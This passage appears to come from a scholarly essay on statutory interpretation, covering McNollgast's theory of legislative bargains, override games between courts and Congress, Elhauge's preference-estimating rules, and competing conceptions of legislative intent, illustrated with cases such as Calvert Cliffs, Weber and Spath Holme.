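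Boudreau, Lupia and colleagues suggest in *The Judge as a Fly on the Wall* (2005) that judges should trust only the sources that the legislators themselves had reason to trust. They compare legislators to witnesses in court. Jurors can believe a witness without knowing the witness's character because perjury carries a penalty. Like an honest witness, though, an honest floor manager can still be mistaken.

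### How far one answer should move a judge

McNollgast give an example of how much a credible statement can add. A judge who has studied a statute thinks there is a 40% chance that the coalition intended reading A, and a 20% chance each for B, C and D. The judge then finds that the floor manager endorsed D in answer to a colleague's question. Suppose such answers are right 90% of the time.

The probability that D is right and the manager endorsed it is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. The probability that D is wrong and the manager endorsed it anyway is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Given the endorsement, the chance that D is right is therefore 0.18 out of 0.26, or 69%. The chance that A is right falls to 15%.

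But the 90% is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it:

| Chance that the manager answers correctly | Chance that D is right | Chance that A is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69% | 15% |
| 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 67% | 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% |

In the bottom row, the judge learns nothing. These figures also assume that a manager who answers wrongly always picks D. If wrong answers were spread evenly among the wrong readings, an answer from a manager who was right 90% of the time would raise D to 87%.

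If the House manager instead endorsed C and the Senate manager endorsed D, McNollgast calculate that C and D would each have a 49% chance of being right, and A only about 1%. The most likely explanation is that both managers told the truth and the two chambers understood the bill differently without noticing. The judge then has good reason to give up A but no way to choose between C and D.

### Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus

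Under the Clean Air Act, states had to submit pollution plans to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked the US District Court for the District of Columbia (1972) to stop the EPA from approving plans that let clean air get significantly worse. The court ordered this on 30 May, and Judge John Pratt published his opinion on 2 June. An appeals court affirmed the decision, and in 1973 the Supreme Court split equally, which left the ruling in place, as Judge Skelly Wright recounted in a later case.

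The Act told the EPA to set national air standards strict enough to prevent harm, and left it to the states to set stricter ones. Pratt held that the opening promise to protect and enhance the air required more than this. McNollgast, drawing on work by the political scientist Shep Melnick, list five pieces of evidence that he used:

| Pratt's evidence | McNollgast's objection |
|---|---|
| A federal guideline of 1969 against significant deterioration | It concerned an earlier Act, which gave the government no power to set national standards |
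| Officials' statement in 1970 that President Nixon's proposals fitted that guideline | Cheap talk |
| A Senate report of 1970 telling the EPA to reject plans that did not preserve clean air as far as practicable | Pratt left out a passage that allowed exceptions |
| A guideline the EPA proposed in 1971 | The EPA withdrew it |
| Statements by committee members at hearings in 1972 | Cheap talk |

McNollgast count only two of the five items as cheap talk, so they exaggerate when they say the ruling relies primarily on cheap talk. They also dismiss the officials' statement too quickly. They accept elsewhere that courts should consider a president's explanation of any wording that Congress later enacts, so they needed to show that Congress had not adopted the administration's wording here.

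McNollgast's best point concerns the Senate report, the only item on the list from people who were shaping the bill in Congress. The passage Pratt omitted would allow air quality to deteriorate where there was "no available alternative", so the committee expected some deterioration, as they argue. But a developer would find that test hard to meet, and it is arguably closer to Pratt's rule than to a right to pollute up to the national limit.

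According to McNollgast, keen environmentalists drafted the bill, including its opening promise, and then had to compromise in the detailed sections to get a majority. Members from undeveloped regions accepted tough emission limits on new factories and power stations, but not a rule that would stop growth. If so, Pratt gave the environmentalists something they had traded away. Congress later failed to overturn his ruling, and McNollgast attributed this to House members who liked the ruling and could block any change.

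### Calvert Cliffs

McNollgast contrast Pratt's ruling with one that Wright had made the year before. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to prepare a "detailed statement" of the environmental effects of any major action. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear power stations, wrote narrow rules for applying it. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland challenged the rules, and the D.C. Circuit decided the case on 23 July 1971. Wright's opinion required the Commission to revise its rules in four respects:

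| Commission's rule | Wright's ruling | Some of the evidence he used |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing boards could ignore environmental issues that nobody raised | Boards must always consider them | The Act's words "to the fullest extent possible", and a warning in the conference report against narrow readings |
| Hearings announced before 4 March 1971 could not cover environmental issues other than radiation | The duty began at once | The Act contained no delay or exemption for pending cases |
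| Boards had to accept other agencies' findings that a plant met minimum standards | Boards must consider whether to demand more | Senator Henry Jackson's explanation of a compromise in the Senate |
| Plants with construction permits from before 1970 faced no environmental review until they sought an operating licence | The Commission must consider changes earlier | Guidelines issued in April 1971 by the Council on Environmental Quality |

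On the first point, Wright wrote that the Commission could not just sit back "like an umpire" and wait for others to raise objections.

The Senate compromise is the kind of evidence McNollgast want judges to look for. Jackson's bill originally required agencies to make an environmental "finding". Senator Edmund Muskie, who sat on a different committee, worried about how this would affect a separate water pollution law. To settle the dispute, the Senate replaced "finding" with "detailed statement" and instructed its negotiators to keep the change when they met the House. Jackson then explained the final text to the Senate as its appointed spokesman. If he had misdescribed the deal, Muskie could have contradicted him, and Jackson would have found it harder to make later deals.

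Support for the other rulings is less even. The Council had no vote on the Act and issued its guidelines more than a year later, although the Act had given it the job of advising agencies. The ruling on timing depends partly on silence, which can have many causes. But Wright had an easier case on timing than the Supreme Court later had in *Landgraf*, because the plants still needed operating licences and the Commission conceded that reviewing them would not be retroactive.

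The decision caused a "furor" in Congress, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1973), because it disrupted the licensing of nuclear plants. Congress responded in 1972 by allowing temporary operating licences for some plants. McNollgast say that Congress was correcting not Wright but the Commission, which had stopped issuing new licences altogether. That is plausible, but they also say that Congress's failure to overturn Pratt does not show he was right. If neither action nor inaction by a later Congress counts against their reading of a bargain, it is hard to test that reading against later events.

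### Reading the record backwards

The legal scholar Victoria Nourse thinks judges can find the important compromises without working out who was pivotal. In *A Decision Theory of Statutory Interpretation* (2012), she recommends following Congress's own rules of procedure and asking what it decided, not what it intended. She tells judges to read the record in reverse, because later decisions about a bill's text override earlier ones, and to prefer evidence that is close to the final wording and specific to the question. She also warns them never to treat the statements of a bill's opponents as authoritative. She points out that judges often make this mistake, though no lawyer would cite a judicial dissent as the majority's opinion.

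One of her cases is *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). A company and a union had reserved half the places on a training programme for Black workers, who held less than 2% of the skilled craft jobs at the plant. Brian Weber, a white worker, sued under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination because of race. The Supreme Court upheld the programme. Justice Rehnquist dissented, relying on House reports and debates to argue that Congress had meant to forbid all racial preferences.

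Nourse objects that much of this material came before the most relevant part of the text existed. To end a filibuster, the bill's supporters in the Senate negotiated a substitute containing a new section, 703(j), which the House could not have debated earlier. It stated that nothing in the employment part of the Act would "require" employers to give preferential treatment because of a racial imbalance. A judge who starts from the last decision would therefore start with 703(j), which does not mention voluntary programmes.

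This narrows the search but does not settle the case. Rehnquist also cited a statement about 703(j) that Muskie made after the filibuster ended, and Nourse thinks it supports the dissent. Congress also kept the original ban on discrimination and enacted it in the same final vote as 703(j). A later addition can override an earlier provision only if the two conflict, and a statement that the law does not require preferences does not obviously conflict with a ban on them.

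Her principles can also conflict. In *Public Citizen v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court interpreted a law on advisory committees "established or utilized" by the president. The word "utilized" first appeared in the conference committee's text. Nourse gives it little independent effect, because the chambers' rules bar conferees from adding new matter and a member could assume that the conferees had followed them. But adding "utilized" was the last decision about the text, so here earlier decisions limit a later one.

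### Doubts about the coalition

Nourse also doubts that judges can reconstruct a coalition from the record. During the 1964 filibuster, President Johnson lent Alaska's senators a plane to fly home after an earthquake, which helped secure their votes to end debate. Another late vote followed a call from the Archbishop of Dubuque. These senators' votes were needed, but a judge can learn nothing about what 703(j) means from the reasons they cast them. Nourse cites Mashaw's worry that McNollgast may have given judges a tool they cannot use.

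Jorgensen and Shepsle ask whether a member belongs to the coalition if she speaks and votes against an amendment, loses, and then votes for the amended bill. A court should ignore her view of the amendment, but her account of the rest of the bill may also reflect the version she would have preferred. McNollgast's rule of excluding people who opposed the bill in key votes could exclude someone whose final vote was essential. On the November 2025 funding bill, the rule would exclude Senator Chuck Schumer, who voted no after helping to settle the wording of the provision that let senators sue over their phone records.

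Strategic votes make the parties to the bargain harder to identify. A member may support an amendment in the hope that it will kill the bill, only to see both pass. Jorgensen and Shepsle warn that a judge could then mistake an opponent of the bill for one of its authors.

Even a trusted spokesman may have more to gain than to lose from a single lie. Suppose a committee chair would gain 10 by misdescribing a clause but lose 40 if colleagues found out. If the chance of being caught is 20%, the expected loss is only 8, so the chair does better by lying. A chair who is about to retire has even less to lose. Courts are badly placed to estimate such figures. McNollgast report that colleagues occasionally remove members for misleading them, but give no examples.

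McNollgast's method would also give considerable weight to the conference report's statement that the 1995 securities law did not codify the Second Circuit's case law. Yet prominent supporters of the law disagreed about what it required. An official explanation may be one faction's attempt to win a point the coalition never settled.

McNollgast suggest reading a statute as if it stated the preferences of one "fictitious decisionmaker" who embodies the coalition's compromises. Jorgensen and Shepsle reply that no single person would deliberately write contradictory titles, though rival factions sometimes do. In a footnote, McNollgast allow for deliberate vagueness but say that the record can still reveal its limits. But the imaginary author is misleading even when the factions reach a real compromise. If protectors who want a pollution limit of 0 and developers who want 10 settle on 5, nobody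 in the coalition considers 5 ideal. A judge who asks what an imaginary moderate would want for a new pollutant may predict a deal that the factions would never have made.

### Terms without a shared aim

Jorgensen and Shepsle nevertheless think the method helps judges tell credible statements from worthless ones. It works best when intent means only the terms on which enough people agreed to let a bill pass. Such terms still exist when there is a majority cycle. Dee and Eli, for example, agreed to combine the harbour and the hospital, though neither wanted the other's project.

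Strategic voting also distorts evidence of a bargain's terms less than evidence of legislators' preferences. If 17 northern Democrats had voted down Powell's amendment in order to save the school bill, a court could not have inferred that most members opposed his condition. But it could reasonably have concluded that the bill passed because its supporters had agreed to leave the condition out.

Reading a statute this way gives the most weight to whoever had the most power over the bill. A committee chair's explanation counts partly because the chair could have stopped the bill, so agenda control affects the interpretation as well as the text. McNollgast say their approach does not depend on a theory of how courts should behave. Someone who thinks agenda control weakens the case for obeying a law will want a further reason to follow the bargain.

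The terms that members agreed on also leave many questions open. If members from undeveloped regions really did refuse to support a ban on making clean air any worse, a court should not read one into the Clean Air Act. But the EPA cannot work out from their refusal how much haze a new power station should be allowed to cause over a canyon.

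## The legislature that passed the law or the one sitting now

None of the members who passed the Clean Air Act in 1970 is still in Congress. If their bargain doesn't settle how much haze a power station may cause, a court could ask what Congress would want today. A court that tries to serve "the legislature" can therefore serve either of two bodies. The enacting legislature is the members, and in the United States the president, who made the statute law. The sitting legislature is the people who hold those offices when the case comes to court.

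The main argument for the enacting legislature is that only its text went through the procedure that makes law. Even if all of today's members want an old statute to mean something new, their wish has no legal force until both chambers pass a bill and, as the National Constitution Center explains, present it to the president. In *A Response to Professor Manning*, Nelson (2005) also argues from legislative supremacy that, other things being equal, judges should prefer methods of interpretation whose results match what legislators thought they were establishing. But the argument from procedure, like Waldron's, supports the text more clearly than the enacting legislators' unwritten expectations, so it offers less guidance where the text doesn't settle the question.

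The sitting legislature has a better claim to represent the people the statute now governs. Voters can remove a member who tolerates too much haze, but they cannot hold accountable someone who left office forty years ago. If the words fairly allow several readings, a judge can choose the one present members would prefer without contradicting what the enactors wrote.

### A game between the court and Congress

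A court that cares about results must also consider how the sitting legislature will respond. In 1992 the legal scholar William Eskridge and the political scientist John Ferejohn analysed this as a game in which a court interprets a statute, and Congress and the president may then override that interpretation with a new law.

Suppose policies run from 0 to 100, the enacting coalition settled on 40, and each chamber acts as one person. The House's ideal point is now 60, the Senate's is 70 and the president's is 55, and each prefers policies closer to its own. If Congress cannot override a veto, a new law needs all three to agree.

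Suppose the court reads the statute at 62. The president would refuse any higher figure and the Senate any lower one, so the reading stands. The same is true of every reading from 55 to 70. Below 55 all three want a higher figure, and above 70 all three want a lower one. The table shows the results if the House writes the new bill and the other two can only accept or refuse it, accepting when they are indifferent:

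| Court's reading | Can all three agree on a change? | Final policy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Yes | 60 |
| 52 | Yes | 58 |
| 55 | No | 55 |
| 62 | No | 62 |
| 70 | No | 70 |
| 80 | Yes | 60 |

A court that faithfully reads the statute at 40 ends up with a law at 60. If the Senate wrote the bill, it could get 70, because the president's ideal is as far from 70 as from 40. A court that wants to keep policy as close as possible to the enactors' 40 should therefore read the statute at 55, which is 15 away rather than 20 or 30.

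A court pursuing its own goals would choose the safe reading it likes best. If it wants 62, it can choose 62, though neither the enactors nor any of the three present players chose that figure. If it wants 90, it should settle for 70, and if it wants 30, it should choose 55. A court loyal to the enactors would also choose 55, so an observer could not tell from that ruling which kind of court had made it.

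Reading the statute at 55 is an odd way to be loyal to the enactors, though, because the court would give it a meaning they did not choose, in order to stop their successors from passing a law they are entitled to pass. If courts should obey the old text because it went through the required procedure, they should obey a new law at 60 for the same reason. On that view, the court should read the statute at 40 and let Congress change it.

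In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court read the Endangered Species Act to stop a nearly finished dam that threatened a small fish, the snail darter. Christiansen and Eskridge (2014) recount in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* that Congress amended the Act the same year. When the amendment failed to save the dam, Congress rescued it directly through a provision in a spending act. The sitting Congress got its way by passing laws, though one of them was a rider.

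Committees can protect a faithful reading. Suppose the chair of a House committee wants 45 and can keep any bill from the floor. The chair prefers 40 to the 60 that would follow if a bill reached the floor, so the chair blocks the bill and the reading at 40 survives. Since 30 and 60 are both 15 away from 45, the chair is indifferent between them and will protect any reading in between.

A court that knew everyone's position and looked ahead would never choose a reading that Congress would override. Schwartz and colleagues explain why overrides happen anyway. In their model, changing the law takes time and effort, and the court doesn't know how much Congress cares about the issue. Suppose that Congress wants 60, that the effort of passing a new law counts as a loss of 30, and that each point between the court's reading and 60 counts as a loss of either 1 or 3, with equal probability. Congress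 will then tolerate a reading up to 30 points away in the first case, but only 10 in the second. A court that wants 90 could safely read the statute at 70, which is 20 points from its ideal. If it chooses 90 instead, it has an even chance of keeping that reading or ending up with 60, for an average distance of 15. The court therefore does better on average by choosing 90, even though Congress overrides it half the time.

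### How often Congress overrides the Supreme Court

In 1991 Eskridge reported that Congress had overridden 121 of the Supreme Court's statutory decisions between 1967 and 1990, far more than most scholars had expected. Christiansen and Eskridge extended the count to 2011, searched more thoroughly, and found 286 overrides of 275 decisions. They counted a statute as an override if it rejected the Court's rule outright or changed that rule enough that the same case or later ones would come out differently.

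The totals depend on which sources researchers use. In 2013, Richard Hasen used congressional committee reports, as Eskridge had in 1991, and concluded that overrides had slowed dramatically after 1991. But committee reports had come to say much less about court decisions. Christiansen and Eskridge therefore also checked every decision that Westlaw, a legal database, marked as superseded by a statute. About half of these turned out not to be overrides, but the rest showed that overrides had peaked in the 1990s, with 86 decisions overridden in four Congresses. They fell after 1998, although every Congress up to 2011 still overrode at least three decisions.

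According to a summary on Election Law Blog, Hasen blamed polarisation, which he thought had also made the remaining overrides more partisan. In the game, the range of safe readings widens if the House, the Senate and the president move further apart, which may be how polarisation reduced overrides. Christiansen and Eskridge object that Congress was more polarised in the 1990s than in the 1980s, yet overrode more decisions. They point to presidents who were willing to bargain with the other party, and suspect that the impeachment of President Clinton in 1998 exhausted the committees that produced most overrides. Their own figures on those committees' output give little support to the idea that impeachment exhausted them.

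SCOTUSblog notes that they expected overrides to recover eventually. As a test, they proposed *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013), which had narrowed protection against workplace harassment and was the kind of ruling Congress used to override. If Congress left *Vance* alone for the rest of the decade, they wrote, that would support the view that the decline was a long-term trend. Congress did leave it alone, and in 2020 The Intercept was still describing overrides as a tool that had fallen out of use over two decades.

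Most congressional overrides of Court rulings update policy, sometimes decades after the ruling. Christiansen and Eskridge distinguish these from the much smaller number of "restorative" overrides, which rebuke the Court and claim to restore a statute's correct meaning. The Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978 was a restorative override of a ruling on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, so the 1978 Congress was claiming to know what a different Congress had meant fourteen years earlier. Although the new text was binding law, the 1978 Congress's account of the old text was only weak evidence of what members had meant in 1964.

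Congress was more likely to override some kinds of rulings, among others those that divided the justices closely, rejected a federal agency's interpretation, or relied on a statute's plain meaning, especially when strong legislative history contradicted that meaning. Christiansen and Eskridge present these as correlations, not causes. Agencies also helped bring about many overrides, so Congress may have heard more about the rulings that agencies disliked. Brudney and Leib (2019), in *Statutory Interpretation as “Interbranch Dialogue”?*, warn that scholars often use the idea of a dialogue between courts and legislatures as little more than a slogan.

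### Whether justices give way to Congress

Congress does seem to respond to ideological distance, as the game assumes. *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions* examines overrides from 1946 to 1990 and finds them more likely when a decision was further from the views of the pivotal legislators. There is much weaker evidence for the game's prediction that justices will foresee this and shift their decisions towards Congress's views.

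Segal (1997), in *Separation-of-Powers Games in the Positive Theory of Congress and Courts*, estimated which decisions Congress could not have reversed and compared them with the justices' own preferences. Many justices already preferred one of those decisions, so they had no reason to adjust to Congress. Among the others, only Chief Justice Earl Warren showed much sign of adjusting.

Tim Groseclose and Sara Schiavoni then found two mistakes in Segal's calculation. First, he had reversed two figures in the formula for the point at which a committee stops blocking a bill. For a chair who wants 45 and expects a bill to end at 60, that point is twice 45 minus 60, or 30, but Segal's version would give 75. Second, he had let Congress pass bills that the president would veto and Congress could not override. After correcting both errors, Segal found that the safe ranges were slightly wider, so Congress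 could have constrained even fewer justices than he had thought. This strengthens the case that justices are usually free to follow their own views, but it also leaves fewer justices whose votes can be used to test whether they would give way under pressure.

Segal, Westerland and Lindquist found no sign in constitutional cases that the Court considered how likely Congress was to override it. But the Court struck down fewer laws when it was ideologically distant from Congress, which fits the idea that it was protecting itself from attacks on its powers.

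### Dynamic interpretation

If fear of Congress rarely influences the justices, they need some other reason to follow present preferences. Eskridge offers one in his theory of dynamic statutory interpretation, set out in a 1987 article and a 1994 book. He argues that judges should consider the text, what the enactors expected, and how law and society have changed since. A clear and recent text will usually settle the case. Judges should give more weight to present circumstances and values the older and more general the statute is, and the more its setting has changed.

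*Weber*, the case about a training programme that reserved places for Black workers, is one of his main examples. In 1964 members of Congress were thinking mostly of employers who refused to hire Black workers. By 1979 it was clear that ending open discrimination would leave many skilled trades almost entirely white for years. On a dynamic view, that is a reason to read the Civil Rights Act as allowing voluntary programmes, even if many of the members who voted for it would have objected.

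Dynamic interpretation differs from obeying the sitting legislature, because a judge might conclude that society's values have changed in a way that present members deny or ignore. Judges who interpret statutes this way therefore cannot always rely on the democratic authority of the people now in office, and they have considerable freedom to decide which changes matter.

*Foreword* (Eskridge and Frickey 1994) connects interpretation to the strategic game by treating law as an equilibrium among institutions. This idea is better at explaining why a reading lasts than why a court should choose it. In the example, every reading from 55 to 70 is stable, so a judge needs a reason other than stability to prefer 57 to 68.

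### Estimating what the legislature could pass

The legal scholar Einer Elhauge wants to leave judges less freedom. His *Preference-Estimating Statutory Default Rules* (2002) proposes that when the ordinary methods of finding a statute's meaning give no clear answer, judges should choose the reading that minimises the expected dissatisfaction of "enactable" preferences. Nelson explains that these are policies that could and would have become law if they had been on the legislative agenda at a particular time. A majority's preference does not count if it could not have got past a committee or a veto.

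Elhauge's rule sometimes favours a reading that is probably not the one the legislature would have chosen. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the legislature would have enacted a limit of 0, a 25% chance of 50 and a 35% chance of 100, and that dissatisfaction rises in proportion to distance:

| Reading | Chance that it matches | Average distance from the legislature's choice |
|---|---|---|
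| 0 | 40% | 47.5 |
| 50 | 25% | 37.5 |
| 100 | 35% | 52.5 |

A judge looking for the most likely intent would choose 0, but Elhauge would choose 50, because a moderate reading avoids the largest errors. He also supports wide use of legislative history, even where it reveals no shared intent, because it can still improve the estimate. Intent sceptics could accept this use, since predicting what would pass does not require a legislature to have a mind.

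Elhauge argues that judges should read an unclear statute to match what the sitting legislature could enact, when there is reliable evidence of this, such as a recent statute or an agency's position. Without such evidence, the judge estimates what the enacting legislature could have passed. He argues that even the enactors would want this order, because while in office they gain influence over how courts read every unclear statute already in force, in exchange for influence over their own few statutes after they leave. A legislature that expected hostile successors might refuse that exchange, especially if it had fought hard for one particular law.

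In 2007 Elhauge wrote that his approach explained why courts deferred to agencies under *Chevron*, because an agency's reading could serve as evidence of what the present government wanted. His theory could still justify deference, but since *Loper Bright* it no longer describes what American courts say they are doing.

Elhauge (2002), in *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules*, argues that judges should sometimes choose a reading that the legislature probably dislikes, as a way to make legislators state what they want. One familiar rule of this kind tells courts to read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If the result is too lenient, prosecutors can ask Congress to change it, whereas prisoners would have little chance of correcting a harsh reading. Christiansen and Eskridge's research supports that assumption, as they found very few overrides that helped prisoners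 or the poor. But the method depends on Congress responding, and it has done so much less often since 1998. Christiansen and Eskridge suggest a fast track. If six justices asked Congress to consider an issue and committees in both chambers reported a bill, each chamber would vote on it without a filibuster.

### Bills that nobody passed

Nelson points out that the rules on who controls the agenda are part of the lawmaking process the Constitution authorises. Nobody thinks a court may treat a bill as law because it would have passed if a committee had released it. Elhauge can reply that his judge is only choosing between readings that the enacted words allow, and has to choose one. That answers the objection that the judge is making law without Congress, but the judge must still guess what would have happened to a bill that may never have existed.

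Judge Easterbrook argued in 1983 that agenda control makes such guesses impossible, even for a court that knows every legislator's preferences. Schwartz and colleagues reply that agenda control can make them easier, because if one person controls the agenda, a court need only predict what that person will do. They concede that justices seldom have perfect information about members' preferences or how hard it would be to pass a new law. This problem resembles the one in the counterfactual test, except that a judge can observe today's politics directly.

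Predicting what could pass is also circular. It depends on what the law would be if nothing passed, and when a statute is unclear, that is what the court has to decide. In the game, if the law would otherwise stand at 40, the House can obtain 60. If it would stand at 52, the House can obtain only 58. If it would stand anywhere from 55 to 70, nothing can pass. A judge therefore has to assume some reading of the statute before estimating which policies could pass.

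Droske's *Congressional Polarization Due to Maximizing Political Satisfaction* (2015) makes a different complaint, that Elhauge's rule fails to prevent congressional deadlock and polarisation. Legislators who can get what they want from a court's estimate may have less reason to compromise on a bill, and may even take firmer positions to influence the estimate. The book review *Preferences, Laws, and Default Rules* (2009) doubts that Elhauge has escaped the old debate, and regards estimating preferences as another way of looking for legislative intent.

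### What a legislature's silence shows

Judges who treat a legislature's failure to change a law as approval overlook disagreement among those who can block a bill, as well as gatekeeping by party leaders. In the game, Congress would leave a reading of 56 in place although the Senate considers it far too low, and a reading of 69 although the president considers it far too high. Judges can infer from this inaction only that no replacement had the support of everyone who could block it. They can infer even less if passing a bill takes time and effort, or if some members have never heard of the ruling.

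In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the short deadline for suing over unequal pay ran from the employer's original decision about pay. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, invited Congress to correct the ruling. The House passed a bill that summer, a Senate filibuster stopped it in 2008, and it became law in January 2009, nine days after a new president took office. Anyone who took the ruling's survival through 2008 as approval would have misread the House, where a majority had voted to correct it.

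Later statutes are better evidence than silence, because Congress passed them, but they can mislead too. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) the Court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco under a law dating from 1938. It relied partly on separate tobacco laws that later Congresses had passed while declining to give the agency that power. Buzbee, in *The One-Congress Fiction in Statutory Interpretation*, criticises the ruling for favouring this later activity over the statute's text. The tobacco laws showed what Congress was prepared to enact when it passed them, but they were a poor guide to what a later Congress would want, and in 2009 Congress gave the agency power over tobacco.

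### The sitting legislature is also a "they"

Buzbee observes that every two years a new Congress brings different members, coalitions and leaders. He thinks Eskridge sometimes writes as if Congress, or society, were a single principal whose changing views judges could follow. Textualists compare words in statutes that different Congresses passed as though one careful author had written them all, a similar assumption that Justice Scalia admitted was a fiction.

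Shepsle's objection therefore applies to the sitting legislature at least as strongly as to the enacting one. In the game, when the starting reading is 40, "what Congress wants now" is 60 if the House writes the bill and 70 if the Senate does.

The people who enacted the law at least accepted the terms of a particular bill. Today's House, Senate and president have made no agreement about the haze in the canyon, so a judge who wants to follow them has to guess what they would agree to.

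## Conceptions of intent that do not add up members' minds

Predicting what today's Congress would agree to and reconstructing what an earlier Congress did agree to both start from the wishes of individual members. Some philosophers and judges think that a legislature's intent does not consist of its members' wishes, and that disagreement among members therefore need not destroy it. A hypothetical law helps to compare their proposals.

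A chamber of 100 members votes 55–45 for a bill that bars factories from discharging solvent into a river without a licence. Of the bill's supporters, 27 are reformers who expect licences to cut pollution. The other 28 are stallers, who expect licences to change almost nothing and hope that a harmless law will weaken a campaign to ban the solvent. A factory then pours its solvent into an unlined pit on the river bank, and the solvent seeps through the soil into the river. The reformers would say the factory needs a licence, and the stallers would say it doesn't.

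The legal scholar Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, describes legislators like these, one who backs a policy because it will work and another who backs it because it is an adequate fig leaf. But he thinks that adding up attitudes is the wrong test of a shared intention. Two strangers walking side by side through a park both intend to walk through it, but they are not taking a walk together. And a company can intend to settle a lawsuit because its general counsel has decided to, even if most of its staff have never heard of the case. So matching intentions are not enough for a group to intend something, and they are not always necessary.

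### Minimal intention

The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that a member who votes for a bill need only intend to make law and intend the text to mean what such a text would normally mean in the circumstances. Members can have this intention without reading the bill, much as a tenant can sign a standard lease without studying every clause. Someone who votes by drunken accident lacks it and, as Flanagan observes, is not truly legislating.

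Raz required this much because giving a legislature the power to make law would have little point if it could not control which law it made. Members who know how people will read a text can control the law by choosing which text to pass. Matczak places Raz's idea beside Waldron's view that legislators have a formal intention to enact a text as law.

All 55 supporters of the licence law had this intention, but a judge can learn from it only that the law means whatever its words conventionally mean. English speakers have no settled convention about whether solvent that seeps out of a pit has been "discharged into a river". Minimal intention adds nothing to the text, so it cannot settle a question that the text leaves open. *Congress Is Not a Court* argues that we should expect ambiguity from Congress, and asks readers to imagine writing a legal brief with 535 co-authors.

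Raz thought intent played almost no role in interpretation, because people normally mean what they say. Doerfler replies that one often can't tell what people have said without knowing what they are trying to do. In 1973 a US appeals court ruled that a starter pistol that could not fire a bullet was not a "deadly or dangerous weapon" under a law about boarding aircraft. In 2002 another appeals court ruled that a car could be such a weapon under a law about assaulting federal officers. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to stop using the armed forces after sixty days unless Congress "has declared war". Congress declared war on Japan in 1941, but nobody thinks this satisfies the condition today, because readers understand that the resolution is meant to limit what presidents can do without Congress.

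*Beyond Legislative Intent* offers a partial defence of convention, arguing that norms of language fix some implied meanings and that competent speakers know these norms without consulting anyone's intentions. If so, convention may explain why an old declaration of war doesn't count, but it is less likely to settle the case of the pit, because competent speakers could easily disagree about it.

### Objectified intent

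Objectified intent is the intent a reasonable reader would attribute to the legislature from the enacted text and its context. For Justice Scalia, that context included the rest of the law. British judges have a similar idea. In *R v Secretary of State for the Environment, Transport and the Regions* (2000), usually called *Spath Holme*, a landlord challenged a ministerial order that capped rents, arguing that Parliament had granted the power only to fight inflation. The House of Lords upheld the order. Lord Nicholls explained that the "intention of Parliament" is the intention a court reasonably imputes to Parliament from the language used, not what the minister, the drafter or even most members had in mind.

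A reasonable reader of the licence law would probably take it as an attempt to keep solvent out of rivers. Factories could easily escape it by digging pits, so the reader would lean towards requiring a licence for pits too. If another statute already regulated waste pits, the reader might conclude that the licence law did not cover them. Both answers go beyond the law's words, but they draw only on other laws and common knowledge.

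The drawback is that the reader may attribute to the legislature an aim that most or even all of the bill's supporters did not have. One can also ask why it should be called intent. Burrows (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, accepts in *Some Issues on Statutory Interpretation* that a group such as Parliament can have an objective intention "at a high level of generality". But he calls it a "fifth wheel on the coach", because judges already have the statute's words, context and purpose. He complains that lawyers tell him Parliament "must have intended" a reading when their real reason is that the alternative would be absurd or would clash with other laws. On this view, the judge in the solvent case should simply say that the narrow reading would make the law too easy to evade.

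Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, defends legislative intent in his Lincoln's Inn lecture *In Defence of Legislative Intention* (2020). He doesn't rely on members' private thoughts, and notes that courts never order legislators to hand over their diaries. In another lecture, he says that courts infer what the legislature "would reasonably have intended" if it had focused on the situation now in dispute. The intent a judge works out this way depends partly on what the judge considers reasonable.

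### Constructive intent

In *Law's Empire* (1986), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a judge interpreting a statute should look for the principles and policies that fit what the legislature did and provide the best political justification for it. Constructive intent is the purpose that this justification gives the statute. Dworkin argued that finding it is unlike working out what a speaker had in mind.

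Ferejohn, in *Legislation, Planning and Deliberation*, explains why a justification might matter more than a motive. Statutes allow the state to coerce people, and those people are entitled to an explanation. Telling the factory's owner that a particular majority happened to win a vote would be a poor explanation, and saying that 28 members wanted to look busy would be a worse one. A judge following Dworkin would therefore ignore the stallers' motive and treat the law as protecting the river. Solvent harms the river whether it arrives through a pipe or the soil, so the factory would probably need a licence.

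This can take a judge far beyond the text, and the result depends on the judge's political convictions. A judge who cared most about fair warning might decide that the law is easiest to justify if it tells factories plainly what they must do, and might let the owner off. The British scholar Trevor Allan describes constructive interpretation as an "imaginary dialogue" with legislators. Collins and Tan share his critic Paul Craig's worry that Allan never makes clear what this metaphor stands for.

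Ferejohn also thinks a constructed intent lacks a certain force unless it really existed and led the legislature to pass the law. *The Normative Construction of Legislative Intent* doubts that judges can expect an intent to meet that requirement. It argues that nobody can interpret a text without attributing communicative intentions to a real or fictional author, and that there is little reason to be confident that large legislatures meet the conditions for a real author. Even if judges must construct an intent, they can acknowledge that they did so rather than present it as something they found.

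### Shared plans

Richard Ekins wants an intent that really existed when the bill passed. He draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who studies what it takes for people to act together. As Ferejohn sets out Bratman's account, two people share an intention to do something if they meet three conditions:

- Each intends that they do it.
- Each intends that they do it because both intend it, and by means of compatible plans.
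- Both know all this, and each knows that the other knows it.

Suppose two people share an intention to go to New York, but one plans to take a local train and the other an express. They will normally try to agree on a train.

The stallers are counting on the licences to fail, so they do not share the reformers' intention to cut pollution. But both groups share the project of deciding, by an agreed procedure, whether the bill becomes law. Even the 45 opponents take part, since they accept the result when they lose.

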